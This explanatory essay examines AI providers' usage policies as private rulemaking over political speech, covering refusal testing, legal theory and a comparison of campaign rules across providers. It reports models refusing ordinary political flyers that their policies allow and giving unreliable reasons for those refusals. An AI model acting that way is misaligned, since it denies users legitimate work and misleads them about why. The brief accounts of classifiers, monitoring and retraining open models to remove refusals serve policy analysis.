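# AI companies' usage policies as private rules for political speech

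## What is a usage policy, and how does it reach political speech?

A usage policy is the part of an AI company's contract that lists what people may not do with its models. Some companies call it an acceptable use policy. The models are mostly large language models, programs that learn from vast amounts of text and write answers, speeches or computer code on request. The companies behind the best-known ones are OpenAI (ChatGPT), Anthropic (Claude), Google (Gemini), Meta (Llama) and xAI (Grok). Each has had to decide how to handle requests for a stump speech, a chatbot that talks to voters, a fake photograph of a candidate or a poem mocking a president. They put some of those decisions into usage policies and build the rest into the models. The companies make these rules without a vote by any legislature, and the rules apply to hundreds of millions of people who use the models to write.

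A provider is a company that develops a model and offers it to others. A deployer is a business or developer that builds its own product on a provider's model, such as a bank with a customer-service chatbot or a two-person firm selling a speechwriting app. Deployers usually connect to the model through an API (application programming interface), which lets one program send requests to another.

### Whom the policy binds

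Anthropic's *Usage Policy* applies to anyone who submits inputs to the company's products. This includes people using the Claude app, developers using the API, customers who get Claude through a cloud company or reseller, and end users of other firms' products that contain Claude. Someone typing into a travel company's chatbot never agreed to anything on Anthropic's website and may not know that Anthropic exists. Anthropic requires deployers of public chatbots to tell users they are dealing with an AI, but the notice need not name Anthropic, Claude or the model. A user can therefore break the policy and have no easy way to find out whose policy it was.

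In practice, deployers police their own customers under rules that someone else wrote, and they risk losing access to the model if they fail. In a help article, Anthropic warns deployers that they may lose access if they don't comply with its terms. It suggests that they assign an ID to each of their users so that they can trace violations, though passing those IDs on to Anthropic is optional.

OpenAI's campaign rules apply just as broadly. According to its help page *Political Campaigning Restrictions*, they cover all users, whether or not they are official campaigns. A retired teacher who opposes the mayor is under the same rule as a presidential candidate's staff. Both companies can make exceptions, Anthropic in contracts with certain government customers and OpenAI case by case for specific partners under its *Usage policies* (2026). Neither gives political campaigning as an example of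 something it might exempt.

### A flyer on its way through the layers

The written policy is one of several things that determine what a model will write. The Oversight Board, an expert body that makes binding rulings on Meta's content decisions, tested ten models from six providers in March 2026 and published the results as *Are LLMs Stifling Political Speech?* (2026). In one test, the Board told the model that there was a protest in a given country and asked for a flyer critiquing, for instance, the president or the king. This is a good test case because the request is so ordinary.

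How the flyer turns out depends first on the training data, the text that the provider chose and filtered and from which the model learned. If that text contains little about a particular prime minister, the flyer may be thin. If much of the text about a king comes from a country where insulting him is a crime, the model may have learned deference along with the facts, without anyone at the provider intending it. The Oversight Board lists such latent bias among the possible causes of what it found. It asked about offices as well as named people, partly because training data covers some politicians far better than others.

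The provider then trains the model further towards the conduct it wants. Several providers describe that conduct in a published behaviour document. OpenAI's is called the Model Spec, and Anthropic calls its own a constitution. According to OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026), the core of the Model Spec is a "chain of command" that ranks instructions by source, with OpenAI above developers and developers above users. A small set of hard rules applies whatever anyone asks. Most of the rest are defaults, which a user or developer can change. Objectivity is a default that only an explicit instruction can override. A request for a flyer attacking a head of government is an explicit instruction, so going by the document's text, the model should write it.

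A model may still refuse to write a flyer that the Model Spec allows. OpenAI gives four reasons why its models depart from the Spec. Training can lag behind the text, which usually describes behaviour up to three months ahead of the present. Training can also teach the wrong behaviour by accident, and it cannot cover every situation. Finally, a model that gave the right answers in training for unintended reasons may go wrong in a new situation. By OpenAI's own standard, a refusal for any of these reasons is a defect, but the person who wanted the flyer still sees a refusal.

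A model refuses when it declines to do all or part of what someone asked. The Oversight Board's count of refusals included limericks about a dictator that did not criticise the dictator. A model generates its stated reason for refusing in the same way as the rest of its text, and the Board warns that such explanations are unreliable accounts of why the model behaved as it did. When asked for a flyer against the King of Thailand, Gemini 3 Pro cited lèse-majesté laws, which make it a crime to insult a monarch, although the Board sent its requests from Australia to servers mainly in the United States. Other models cited a general policy against criticising named leaders but then produced the same flyer about Donald Trump or Charles III.

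The system prompt comes next. It contains standing instructions that the model receives before the user's words. The provider writes one for its own app, and the deployer writes one for its product. The flyer request probably fails here in the bank's chatbot, because the bank has told the model to stick to accounts and cards, not because of any view about politics. The Board used a bare system prompt that told the models to follow the user's instructions exactly, and it switched off the extra safety filters of the cloud companies that hosted them. As far as an outsider can judge, the remaining refusals came mostly from the models themselves.

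Ordinary accounts are also subject to classifiers, automated systems that flag or block prompts and outputs that may break the rules. Anthropic's classifiers are versions of Claude prompted or specially trained for the job, and several can run at once during a conversation, each checking for one kind of harm. According to Anthropic's *Building safeguards for Claude* (2025), a classifier that detects a likely violation can trigger extra instructions in the system prompt to steer the reply, and in a narrow set of cases Anthropic can stop the reply altogether. The company's example of steering is spam and malware, and nothing suggests that it steers protest flyers. If it did, the user would get a blander flyer with no sign that the reply had been steered.

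Two people can also get different results from the same prompt. Anthropic's *Our Approach to User Safety* says the company may temporarily apply more sensitive filters to users who have repeatedly broken its rules. The company concedes that its filters can flag acceptable content and miss violations, and its usage policy says that a block does not by itself indicate a violation.

A picture on the flyer brings more checks. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.5 System Card* describes three for its current image models. A language model first vets the request, a monitor examines all text and photographs going into the image generator (such as an uploaded snapshot of the prime minister), and another check examines the finished picture before the user sees it. When OpenAI tested this system on prompts designed to produce forbidden images, one of its two models still answered most of the political prompts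 with a picture. It returned an image that the automated grading counted as safe for 90.4% of the political prompts, while the checks blocked 9.2% and missed 0.35%.

A company can also alter a request instead of granting or refusing it. OpenAI reports in *Election information and safeguards in 2026* that since October 2026 it has turned requests for images that depict election interference, or that may discourage voting, into cartoons. A user who asked for a realistic image of a prime minister stuffing a ballot box would presumably get a cartoon.

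Even if the flyer gets through all this, its author may still be in breach of the usage policy, which governs what people do with a model, whether or not the model complied. OpenAI forbids what it calls scaled campaign messaging, meaning campaign content that someone makes or distributes in volume for or against a candidate, party or ballot measure. One flyer for one demonstration looks safe, but fifty versions for fifty neighbourhoods do not, even if a person reads each before it goes out. OpenAI gives no number at which scale begins, so it is unclear whether the rule covers a single design that volunteers photocopy ten thousand times. The target also matters, because a prime minister seeking re-election is a candidate and a king is not. As worded, the rule would not apply to a flyer against the king.

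Much of this cannot be seen in a single conversation. OpenAI acknowledges that a model rarely knows the user's full situation or what will happen to the text afterwards. Rules about scale therefore depend on someone watching accounts over time. Anthropic summarises individual interactions and analyses the summaries together to catch conduct that looks bad only in aggregate. Its examples include automated influence operations, which are coordinated efforts to sway opinion while hiding who is behind them. Penalties at this stage apply to the account. Anthropic may warn users, slow or limit their access, or suspend or terminate it. OpenAI's *Transparency & content moderation* lists similar penalties and provides for an appeal, but OpenAI says only that it "may" notify users and give reasons.

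How much of this an outsider can inspect varies a good deal from layer to layer.

| Layer | What outsiders can read | What the user notices |
|---|---|---|
| Training data | General descriptions of the sources and filters | Nothing directly |
| Training towards a behaviour document | The document, but not the full training method | A refusal or a watered-down text, perhaps with an unreliable reason |
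| System prompt | Anthropic publishes prompts for its own apps; deployers need not publish theirs | Usually nothing |
| Classifiers | That they exist, and broadly what they look for | A block, or no sign at all if the system steers the reply |
| Usage policy | The full text | Whatever the user troubles to read, if the user knows which provider is involved |
| Account sanctions | The list of possible penalties | A warning or a loss of access |

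Even the parts of a usage policy that people can read are not enough to predict how a model will behave next month. *LLM Civic Discourse*, a short primer on research into how language models handle politics, cites monitoring over time which showed that companies had changed their moderation of politically sensitive topics without announcing it.

### Users, answers and advertisements

The flyer falls under one of three subjects that providers regulate, which people tend to confuse in public debate. OpenAI's election page covers all three. It restricts what users may do with the model by banning scaled campaign messaging. It also sets out what the model itself should write about politics. ChatGPT should be objective by default, and OpenAI tests it for political bias. Finally, the page rules out political advertisements on the platform.

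These rules apply to different people. A user who runs a campaign mailing through ChatGPT can lose the account, but one who gets it to write a partisan rant in private hasn't broken the objectivity standard, which applies to the OpenAI staff who train the model. Providers also set themselves different standards. *LLM Civic Discourse* contrasts OpenAI's "objectivity" with Anthropic's "even-handedness", and cites press reports that Google's Gemini has been far more reticent than its rivals about political figures and elections. Users who asked Gemini about a candidate and got no answer had broken no rule, because the limit was Google's decision about what its own product would discuss.

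The advertising rule is the most familiar of the three, since newspapers and broadcasters have long chosen which ads to carry. When OpenAI began running ads on ChatGPT, it listed political content among the categories it restricted or disallowed. It also keeps all ads out of conversations about politics. OpenAI presents its refusal of political ads as consistent with the ban on scaled campaigning, and has announced the refusal only for the current election cycle.

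A provider can be strict about what its model says and relaxed about what users do with it. OpenAI lets a campaign use ChatGPT to draft a fiercely partisan speech, provided that a person delivers it, but ChatGPT should stay neutral when a voter asks about the candidate. When a model refuses to write a flyer, it is often impossible to know whether the provider was enforcing a limit on users or the model treated the flyer as its own opinion.

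### Models that anyone can download

Most of these layers exist only because the provider runs the model on servers that it or a business partner controls. Anyone can download the parameters of an open-weight model, the numbers that training produces, and run it without the provider's supervision. Meta's Llama 4 and the models of the Chinese company DeepSeek are well-known examples. A campaign office that runs Llama on its own machine writes its own system prompt and decides whether any classifier checks the output. It has no account for Meta to suspend. Meta's use policy still formally applies, but Meta cannot see what the machine produces and would learn of fifty thousand personalised flyers only if somebody told it or it traced them back.

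A downloaded model does keep the effects of its training. The Oversight Board accessed Meta's Llama 4 Maverick and two DeepSeek models through cloud services with the hosts' filters off, and reports that models from both companies were still less willing to criticise governments that restrict speech. A downloaded model can therefore refuse a request for the flyer even when nobody is supervising it. With some skill and hardware, its new owner can train it further to remove the reluctance, which a customer of a closed model usually can't do.

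Many deployers, though, rent an open-weight model from a cloud company instead of downloading it. The host then takes over much of the provider's role, with its own contract and filters. The Board could switch those filters off because it was the paying customer. Someone using a product built on the same service would have had to accept the deployer's settings.

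## In what sense are these policies a kind of law?

A usage policy resembles a statute more than it resembles most contracts. Two firms that sign a contract usually negotiate a particular deal, whereas an AI provider writes general rules in advance for millions of strangers, almost none of whom can change a word. This is private rulemaking, in which a body other than a state sets general rules for other people's conduct. Breaking a usage policy is not in itself a crime, however, and the provider can close an account but cannot fine or arrest anyone. Legal scholars developed the theory of private rulemaking for the early internet and then for social networks, and it fits AI companies well in some respects and badly in others.

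### From code to governors

Around 2000, the law professor Lessig argued in *Lawrence Lessig on the increasing regulation of cyberspace* that software regulates people whether or not a government does. His main example was TCP/IP, the internet's basic set of protocols, which moves data between networks without identifying its content or sender. This protected speech, because a censor could not easily find the speaker or sort the content. But the protection depended on a design choice, and companies were already building tools to identify users and rate content without any government order. Lessig concluded that programmers would regulate people in any case, and that the open question was whether anyone else would have a say in the values they built into software.

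Chatbots start with roughly the conditions for control that Lessig feared the internet would develop, because a language model has to process a request's content to answer it, and the provider can often link the request to an account. Training also works much like code as Lessig describes it. If a model refuses to write a flyer against a king, the user doesn't get the flyer, even though they have disobeyed nothing and face no penalty.

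Lessig's account of code as law fits AI models less well in one respect. He wrote that people choose what code does, because people write it. Nobody writes a model's refusals line by line, and OpenAI admits that training can teach behavior it did not intend. A model may therefore enforce a rule that nobody at the provider adopted. The provider did not make such a rule, but it bears some blame for it because it chose to release the model and can retrain it.

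In *The New Governors*, Klonick (2018) used interviews and internal documents to describe how Facebook, YouTube and Twitter decided what content to leave up. The platforms had detailed rules, trained staff to apply them, and regularly revised them under pressure from governments, the press and outside groups. She concluded that lawyers should treat a platform as a system of governance between the state and the speaker, rather than ask whether it is more like a newspaper, a broadcaster or a company town.

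Klonick also credited the platforms with opening publishing to almost everyone and often resisting governments' demands to take things down. But she worried that users had little influence over them. In 2016, a live Facebook video of the aftermath of the fatal police shooting of Philando Castile, an American motorist, disappeared from the site and returned hours later with a warning label. Facebook blamed a "technical glitch" and gave no details. Users who disliked such decisions could leave or try to get a government, a newspaper or a lobby group to pressure the company.

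Like the platforms Klonick studied, AI providers have written rules and face outside pressure, but trained staff decide far fewer of the cases because the model handles most requests as they arrive. Those platforms also needed users to keep returning, so they had to care what users expected. AI providers sell to deployers as well, and a bank that deploys a model would probably be happy if the model never discussed politics.

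Balkin (2018), in *Free Speech Is a Triangle*, gives the state a larger role. His triangle has states at one corner, the companies that own digital infrastructure at another, and speakers at the third. A state can threaten speakers directly with fines or prison, which Balkin calls old-school regulation. It can also press the companies to control speakers, which he calls new-school regulation. One of his examples is Germany's 2017 Network Enforcement Act (NetzDG), which threatened social networks with penalties for failing to remove certain unlawful posts quickly. The companies also govern speakers on their own initiative, through contracts and code. Balkin compares this private governance to a nineteenth-century autocracy that leaves people their basic civil freedoms but responds to public opinion only in limited ways and makes exceptions for the powerful.

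New-school regulation leads to what lawyers call collateral censorship, in which the state punishes one party for the speech of another. A social network has less reason to defend a stranger who posts on it than a newspaper has to defend its own reporter. Losing one user costs the network almost nothing, while a fine may cost it a great deal, so it deletes too much.

AI providers fit neither case neatly. Their products write the text, so it can embarrass them much as an article can embarrass a newspaper, but they did not choose the user and have no stake in the flyer. If a government threatened them over political texts, they would fear blame as a publisher does but feel no loyalty to the author. By Balkin's reasoning, they might then refuse to write such texts even more readily than a social network deletes posts.

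The triangle is also a reason to ask what caused a refusal. When Gemini cited lèse-majesté laws and declined to write a flyer against the King of Thailand, the cause could in principle have been pressure from Thailand, Google's own caution or a pattern in the training data. These would look the same to the user, but only pressure from Thailand would make the refusal state censorship.

In *Digital constitutionalism*, Suzor (2016) judges private rules by the rule of law, the ideal that people with power should use it under known rules and not as they please. He read the terms of service of the 15 largest English-language social media platforms. All of them gave the company broad discretion, and most let it close an account at any time, for any reason or none. Every company could also change its terms on its own. About half promised to tell users about changes, while several expected users to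 keep checking the page.

In 2009, Facebook began letting users vote on changes to its terms, and the result was binding if at least 30% of active users took part. In 2012, 668,872 people voted, and 88% of them opposed the changes. Turnout was less than 1% of Facebook's users, so the result was not binding. The company made the changes and also ended binding votes.

Suzor complains that terms of service allocate power, as a constitution does, but rarely limit it. He focuses mostly on how companies make and apply the rules rather than on what the rules should allow, which people will continue to disagree about. The same approach works for AI providers. People who disagree about whether a chatbot should write attack ads can still agree that its provider shouldn't ban users under a rule it never published.

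### Eight questions for a usage policy

The best-known checklist for this kind of test comes from *The Morality of Law* (1964), by the American legal philosopher Lon Fuller. The book tells of an inept king called Rex who tries to give his subjects laws and fails in eight ways. He fails to make law at all because his subjects cannot work out what he wants from them or rely on it once they have. This failure does not depend on whether his rules are cruel or foolish.

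Each of Rex's failures corresponds to a requirement, and each requirement becomes a question that one can put to a usage policy.

| Requirement | How a ruler fails it | Question for a usage policy |
|---|---|---|
| General | Decides every case ad hoc | Does one rule apply to all users, or does the provider decide campaign by campaign? |
| Public | Keeps the rules from the people they bind | Can everyone under the policy find and read it, including people who meet the model inside another firm's product? |
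| Prospective | Punishes people under a rule made later | Can a provider close an account over leaflets that its rules allowed at the time? |
| Clear | Writes rules that nobody understands | Can a campaign volunteer tell from the text how many versions of a leaflet are too many? |
| Consistent | Makes rules that contradict each other | Do the usage policy, the behaviour document and the help pages allow and forbid the same things? |
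| Possible to obey | Demands what people cannot do | Can a deployer really prevent the uses for which it must answer? |
| Stable | Changes the rules too often for anyone to plan | Will the rule that a campaign reads in spring still hold on election day? |
| Applied as written | Enforces something other than the announced rules | Does the model refuse what the policy forbids and help with what it allows, whoever the politician is? |

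Reading the documents largely answers most of these questions, but not the last. Fuller was concerned with officials who depart from a declared rule. When a model refuses a request, it may do so only because it has learned a tendency to decline similar requests, with no official involved and no rule consulted.

*Bending the Rules*, by Keydar, Mor and colleagues, describes a related problem in Facebook's moderation of hate speech. The company's written policies have become more and more rule-like, while its AI enforcement seems to work like a loose standard. A speed limit is a rule that drivers can check against their speedometer, whereas "drive carefully" is a standard, and drivers can only guess what a given officer will consider careful.

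An AI model may refuse to write what its provider's usage policy allows, or write what the policy forbids. Many people would assume that the policy allows whatever the model writes, so a user whom the provider later suspends has in effect been misled, even if nobody intended it.

Stability also needs checking in both the policy's text and the model's behavior. A provider can leave its policy unchanged for a year while replacing the model several times, and each new model may allow or refuse different requests.

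Fuller's eight requirements do not cover what a rule may forbid. A provider that published a clear and permanent ban on mocking heads of government, and enforced it as written, would do well on all eight. The requirements also cover little of the procedure for applying rules. The legal philosopher Waldron argues for a second list alongside Fuller's that includes hearings and the chance to answer the evidence. A suspended user would then be told the reason and could put a case to someone other than the person or system that made the decision.

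A more basic question is whether a company should have to meet such standards at all. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Rule of Law* (2016) points out that the ideal treats officials and private citizens differently. A citizen may do whatever the law does not prohibit, but many would presume that officials may act only where the law authorises them. A homeowner can turn a guest away on a whim, for example, while a licensing office needs a legal basis to refuse an applicant. Applying Fuller's questions to a provider assumes that it is at least somewhat like the licensing office, and whether it is depends on how much power it has.

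### Taking a post down and declining to write one

Klonick, Balkin and Suzor wrote mainly about companies that carry other people's words. When a social network removes a post, it removes something that already exists, so the author may still have the text, followers may notice that the post is missing, and somebody can ask why. People could see that the Castile video had gone. Suzor recounts that mothers whose breastfeeding photographs Facebook took down complained for years, until the company spelled out more exactly what it would remove. When a model declines to write a flyer, nothing disappears from public view. Only the person who asked sees the refusal, and that person rewords the request, tries another model or gives up.

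The refusal looks like the harsher measure if we judge by timing. Lawyers have long been especially wary of prior restraint, in which people need permission before they can speak. English printers lived under such a system in the sixteenth and seventeenth centuries. Balkin objects that the speaker has to wait while the official is free to do nothing, and that the decision may come in secret and without a hearing. He sees many of the same features when companies block or remove posts to avoid trouble with states. A model's refusal comes even earlier, before there is a manuscript for a censor to read.

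That censor, though, could stop the printing, while an AI provider can only withhold help. Someone it turns away can still write the flyer by hand and post it anywhere, whereas someone banned from a large social network loses the audience along with the post. An AI provider therefore has less power over any one determined speaker than a social network does.

Many people lack the determination or practice to get around a refusal. A party with paid speechwriters loses a few minutes, but a tenant who wants to attack the housing minister in a second language may end up without a leaflet. Users may also print a watered-down flyer without realising that a sharper one was possible, whereas a social network that deletes a post usually leaves the author's words unchanged. Secretaries, speechwriters and friends used to have this influence over drafting, and they did not all work for the same few firms.

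Public pressure also won't correct a private refusal as easily. Klonick found that press coverage and outside groups helped change platforms' rules, but both depend on somebody noticing a problem. A user can post a screenshot of a refusal, and occasionally one makes the news. But a screenshot can't show whether a model treats one politician worse than another across thousands of requests. Finding that out takes a deliberate test like the Oversight Board's.

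AI providers and social networks differ only partly in this respect, since social networks block some uploads before anyone sees them and AI providers also punish accounts after the fact. Still, an AI provider generally has less power than a social network in any single case, though its power across all cases is harder to check. How much that overall power matters depends on how many people draft political texts with a model and stop at the first refusal.

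### Is it only a contract?

Calling these policies law and the companies governors may seem overblown. A company offers a product on certain terms, and people who dislike them can go elsewhere. Kao sets out a libertarian version of this argument, drawn from the philosopher Robert Nozick, in which owners may control their property as they wish, users join voluntarily, and the state has no business interfering. Competition is at least possible, as the rise and fall of the social network MySpace showed. According to Suzor, the law's usual response to an unhappy user also amounts to "if you don't like it, leave".

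This argument works better for chatbots than for social networks. Leaving Facebook means leaving friends and followers behind, but someone whose chatbot won't write a flyer can paste the same request into a rival's within a minute, and switching doesn't itself make the flyer less useful. Suzor's reply that users are not really free to leave established networks is therefore much weaker for chatbots.

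Suzor's point about consent holds up better. Very few users of social networks read the terms, and individuals can't realistically negotiate them. He adds that contracts are never purely private, because the state enforces them. People who use an AI model through another firm's product have not even clicked through the model provider's terms. Someone unhappy with one speechwriting app may switch to another that runs on the same model.

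*Assembling platform governance as private ordering in the age of generative AI* (Su and Chan, 2025) draws on earlier research to describe how smaller firms come to depend on the large companies whose models they rent. Someone choosing among twenty apps may therefore have only three or four underlying models to choose from.

Schrör, Keiner and colleagues (2022), in *Entscheidungsträger im Internet*, a German volume on private decision-making online, trace the power of social platforms to market concentration. A few companies decide what people may say online, a task that normally falls to the state. The best-known AI models also come from only a handful of companies, although skilled users can avoid those companies' rules by running open-weight models, an option Facebook users never had for its platform.

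Even with several competitors, users have little choice if the companies all have the same rules. Klonick warned in 2018 that as platforms' policies grew alike, people with unpopular things to say would find it harder to post them anywhere. Su and Chan offer some evidence that AI and social media policies are developing together. They tracked the language of policies from OpenAI, Facebook, Twitter/X and TikTok from 2022 to 2024, and found that the companies' emphasis on privacy and accountability tended to change together, while their emphasis on user choice and the platform's own power diverged.

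This is weak support for the claim that switching is pointless. The study measured how often the policies invoked certain values, not whether they allowed campaign leaflets. Its statistical tests show whether changes in one company's wording help to predict changes in another's, but they don't show that one caused the other. There is also evidence against the claim. Gemini was reportedly reluctant to discuss elections, and users it turned away could try rivals that were more willing.

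The company can also argue that a chatbot's output is its own product, and that nobody should force it to produce political material it dislikes. Klonick rejected the comparison between platforms and newspapers partly because platforms don't commission what people post. That reason doesn't apply to a chatbot, which composes the text itself. In the United States, the First Amendment protects at least some choices of this kind. Balkin (2023), in *Free Speech Versus the First Amendment*, expects it to benefit mainly companies rather than users when their interests clash. German courts have been more willing to review large networks' terms.

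The argument is strongest when a voter asks a chatbot to assess a candidate. It is weaker when a user wants a flyer to hand out under the user's own name, because the provider is then closer to a ghostwriter than to a newspaper. Ghostwriters may also turn down work, and nobody calls it censorship, because there are thousands of others to ask. But if three or four firms did most of a country's ghostwriting, their political preferences would be a matter of public concern.

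Even if companies had wide freedom over content, the question of how they should treat users would remain. Balkin opposes holding social networks to the First Amendment because they could then hardly ban abuse or arrange anyone's feed. But he thinks they should respect free speech and due process when they handle complaints. An AI provider could likewise decline to write attack ads and still owe its users a readable rule, notice of changes and an honest explanation when it closes their accounts.

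A usage policy resembles law more for some people than for others. For a political consultant who subscribes to three rival chatbots, it is little more than a contract. It is closer to law for someone who can only use the model their employer or school has chosen, under the rules of a company they have no agreement with.

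## What do the main providers allow and forbid in politics today?

AI companies' rules on political use differ widely, which matters to someone who can use only one company's model. As of late 2026, Anthropic has no rule against a campaign using Claude to write ten thousand honest text messages, but OpenAI forbids a campaign from writing the same messages with ChatGPT. Midjourney, an image generator, forbids making even one campaign poster. xAI's policy does not mention elections.

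The passages on politics are short. Midjourney bans campaign images in one sentence, and Google covers democratic processes in one line of a longer list. Since usage policies list prohibitions, people may generally do what they leave out. A campaign manager therefore has to check what a policy omits as carefully as what it prohibits.

### OpenAI forbids campaigning at scale

The current version of OpenAI's usage policy took effect on 20 November 2026. It forbids "political campaigning, lobbying, foreign or domestic election interference, or demobilization activities" without defining any of these terms. The ban appears right after fraud, spam and impersonation in a list of uses that OpenAI regards as deceiving or exploiting people or interfering with their rights. Under this list alone, a candidate would break the rules by asking ChatGPT to shorten a speech.

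In a help article, OpenAI greatly narrows the ban by defining political campaigning as scaled campaign messaging. This includes text, audio and images, and the advocacy can be implied, so an email that praises the mayor's record without mentioning the election could count. A mass mailing in favour of stricter pesticide rules would not count unless pesticides were on the ballot, though it might fall under the separate ban on lobbying.

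OpenAI allows campaigns to use ChatGPT for staff memos, event logistics, summaries of polls and public records, coding, cybersecurity, budgeting and legal compliance. They may also use it to help draft a speech, script or talking points that a person will deliver, or to think up slogans. On its election page, OpenAI also lists translation and "everyday writing". In nearly all of these uses, the text either stays inside the campaign or is delivered to the public by a person.

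Most of the forbidden uses involve distributing campaign messages through software, including emails, texts, robocalls, push notifications, social media posts and personalised ads. OpenAI also forbids using its models to decide which voter or donor should get which message, and connecting campaign content to other companies' distribution tools. Fake endorsements and fake letters from voters are also forbidden, but those would be dishonest at any scale.

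Some of these bans are broader than the word "scaled" suggests. A campaign may not produce messages for separate groups of voters, even if a person reviews each one before it goes out. It also may not run a public chatbot, even one that identifies itself as an AI or only answers journalists' questions. OpenAI suggests that campaigns ask themselves whether they are building a workflow that creates or adapts messages in volume or automates sending them. That question is more useful than the definition because it shows that OpenAI is concerned with automation as well as volume.

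OpenAI says the limits are meant to give the public, civil society and governments more time to adapt to AI. That makes them sound temporary, but the company gives no date or condition for lifting them.

Campaigns also can't advertise in ChatGPT. OpenAI confirmed in October 2026 that it still takes no political ads. Google and Meta have sold political ads for years, but they set rules for them. Google's trust and safety chief, Richardson (2026), writes in *How we're supporting the 2026 U.S. midterm elections* that the company requires political advertisers to verify themselves and disclose synthetic content. Meta (2026) requires advertisers to disclose AI in certain political ads, and in June it began adding information to ads it detects were made with other companies' AI tools.

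### Anthropic forbids deception

Anthropic's current policy, in force since 12 November 2026, forbids dishonest campaign methods for any cause but does not ban campaigning itself. An earlier version forbade users to promote a candidate, party or issue, or to ask for votes or donations.

Many of the rules concern who is really speaking. Under Anthropic's policy, users may not invent people or organisations to make an opinion look more popular than it is (astroturfing). They may not hide who sponsored a message meant to sway the public, or spread such a message through websites falsely presented as independent. They may not plant misleading sources for search engines and AI systems to find. For example, a party could not set up twenty fake local newspapers in the hope that a chatbot would quote them.

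In a separate passage on elections, Anthropic forbids automated calls or messages at scale to voters or officials if they conceal their artificial origin. Under this rule, a campaign could make fifty thousand calls in a synthetic voice if it disclosed that the voice was synthetic. Users also may not fabricate statements by real candidates, pass off synthetic media of them as genuine, or spread false or misleading information about candidates, parties, policies or voting.

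The rules on voter turnout show how Anthropic and OpenAI differ. Anthropic forbids using deception or intimidation to discourage people from voting, so an opposition group that believes an election is rigged could apparently use Claude to argue openly for a boycott. OpenAI bans "demobilization activities" without that qualifier, which, read literally, covers calls for a boycott too, although OpenAI probably had voter suppression in mind.

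Anthropic also forbids using Claude to analyse or identify specific content to censor on behalf of a government organisation. A ministry may not give Claude a week's newspapers and ask which articles to suppress. Most rules restrict what users write, but this one protects people who may never have used Claude. OpenAI has a general ban on interfering with human rights, but neither it nor Google, Mistral or xAI has a specific rule against censorship.

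Anthropic's censorship rule exempts content moderation unless it serves one of the forbidden purposes. A social network can therefore use Claude to enforce its own rules. But if a government ordered the network to find and remove every post that insults the president, the network could call this moderation even though it would be doing the government's work. The policy contains no test for telling the two apart. Anthropic can also make exceptions for certain government customers, and it has not ruled out exceptions to the censorship rule.

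Anthropic forbids tracking people without their consent by monitoring their online activities, communications or associations, including through previously collected data. Under this rule, a campaign could probably target voters by district and age, but probably not by what they have posted about immigration.

### Google, Meta, xAI and Mistral have few political rules

Google's *Generative AI-Prohibited Use Policy* (2024) has one line about politics, which forbids users from facilitating misleading claims about governmental or democratic processes "in order to deceive". This clearly covers a false polling date. A candidate's divorce is not a democratic process, so the line doesn't cover lies about it, though Google's general ban on deceptive actions might. Google may make exceptions for educational, documentary, scientific or artistic reasons, or where the public benefit substantially outweighs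 the harm.

Google also publishes *Policy guidelines for the Gemini app*, which describe what Gemini itself should avoid producing. They have no section on politics or elections. The section on harmful factual errors covers only health, safety and finances, so it would not normally apply to an invented quotation from a senator.

This makes Google look more permissive than its products have been. In September 2026, Richardson announced extra protections against misleading election-related images but did not describe which images they would stop. For *How OpenAI, Google, and Anthropic Plan to Handle the 2026 US Midterms*, an analysis for the policy magazine Tech Policy Press, Bernard (2026) tried election queries in June. Google's default search still left out AI-written content, while Gemini and Search's AI Mode answered. No one could have predicted any of this from the two policies alone.

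Meta has several sets of rules that are easy to confuse. Its *Llama 3 Acceptable Use Policy* does not mention elections or campaigns, but it forbids intentional deception, including disinformation, defamation, fake engagement and impersonating people without consent or legal right. It also forbids presenting the model's output as human-generated. Meta kept the clause on deception in its *Llama 4 Acceptable Use Policy*.

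Meta's election announcements mostly concern Facebook and Instagram. Bernard found nothing in the company's 2026 statement about safeguards for Llama or the Meta AI assistant. Developers who use Meta's newer models through its API are subject to the Model API Acceptable Use Policy, not the Llama rules, according to terms that the archive ConductAtlas recorded in August 2026.

xAI now publishes its rules under the name SpaceXSI. SpaceXSI's *Acceptable Use Policy* (2026), in force since 14 August, contains no rule about elections, candidates or voters. A campaign has to work with general bans on deceptive impersonation, spam, forged endorsements and showing people in a "false light". Bernard likewise found no clear election policy, and cites the San Francisco Standard, a local news site, which reported that xAI's model will happily endorse candidates. The policy does not address that, since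 it governs what users do.

The French company Mistral has a short rule on misinformation. Its *Usage Policy* (2025) forbids content that is "deliberately misleading, false, or intended to deceive", such as false information that undermines a civic or political process. ConductAtlas found the rule still in place in September 2026. The policy applies only to products on Mistral's own platform, so it doesn't cover someone who downloads one of the company's open models or runs a Mistral product on their own servers.

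Meta's Llama policy also covers downloaded copies of the model, but DeepSeek released R1 in 2025 under the MIT licence, a standard open-source licence with no list of forbidden uses. DeepSeek's own app and API have separate terms, which may treat political use differently.

### Image, voice and search companies ban the subject

Midjourney's *Community Guidelines* forbid users to make images for a political campaign or to influence an election. The ban covers even a single honest poster for a neighbour's council campaign. It also covers images that never leave a private chat, because Midjourney applies its rules to private images too. The company also forbids offensive or inflammatory images of public figures. ConductAtlas confirmed in September 2026 that the campaign ban was still in place.

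ElevenLabs, which makes synthetic voices, has set similar rules. ElevenLabs' *An update on our preparation for elections* (2024) describes a ban on promoting any candidate, issue or position and on asking for votes or donations. The company also forbade users to mimic the voices of candidates and elected officials. The ban on promoting issues also covered speech unrelated to elections, such as a recorded appeal to save a local library. The company has since updated its rules, most recently on 9 October in ElevenLabs' *Prohibited Use Policy* (2026). That policy also applies to people who use the voices through another company's product.

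Perplexity, an AI search company, prohibits use for political campaigns, according to Bernard. ConductAtlas's machine-written summary of the policy mentions a ban on disinformation and a duty to tell people when they are talking to an AI, but no campaign ban. The summary may have omitted the campaign ban, so Bernard's account is better evidence.

### Five requests from one campaign

Suppose a candidate for mayor wants five things from an AI model: a stump speech to deliver in person; 10,000 text messages tailored to different groups of voters, which a staff member will review; a website chatbot that identifies itself as an AI; a photorealistic picture of the incumbent asleep in a bathtub full of parking fines; and fundraising emails.

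We assume that the campaign's claims are true, that it breaks no law and that everyone on its lists agreed to hear from it. Consent matters because several providers forbid spam without defining it. In the table, "allowed" means no rule forbids the use, and "unclear" means the policy's wording supports more than one answer.

| Provider | Stump speech | 10,000 segmented texts | Chatbot with an AI label | Satirical image | Fundraising emails |
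|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Allowed | Forbidden | Forbidden | Unclear: may it "confuse authenticity"? | Forbidden in volume; unclear for one email |
| Anthropic | Allowed | Unclear whether they need an AI label | Allowed | Allowed if clearly disclosed as satire | Unclear whether they need an AI label |
| Google | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed | Unclear: insults forbidden, art may be exempt | Allowed |
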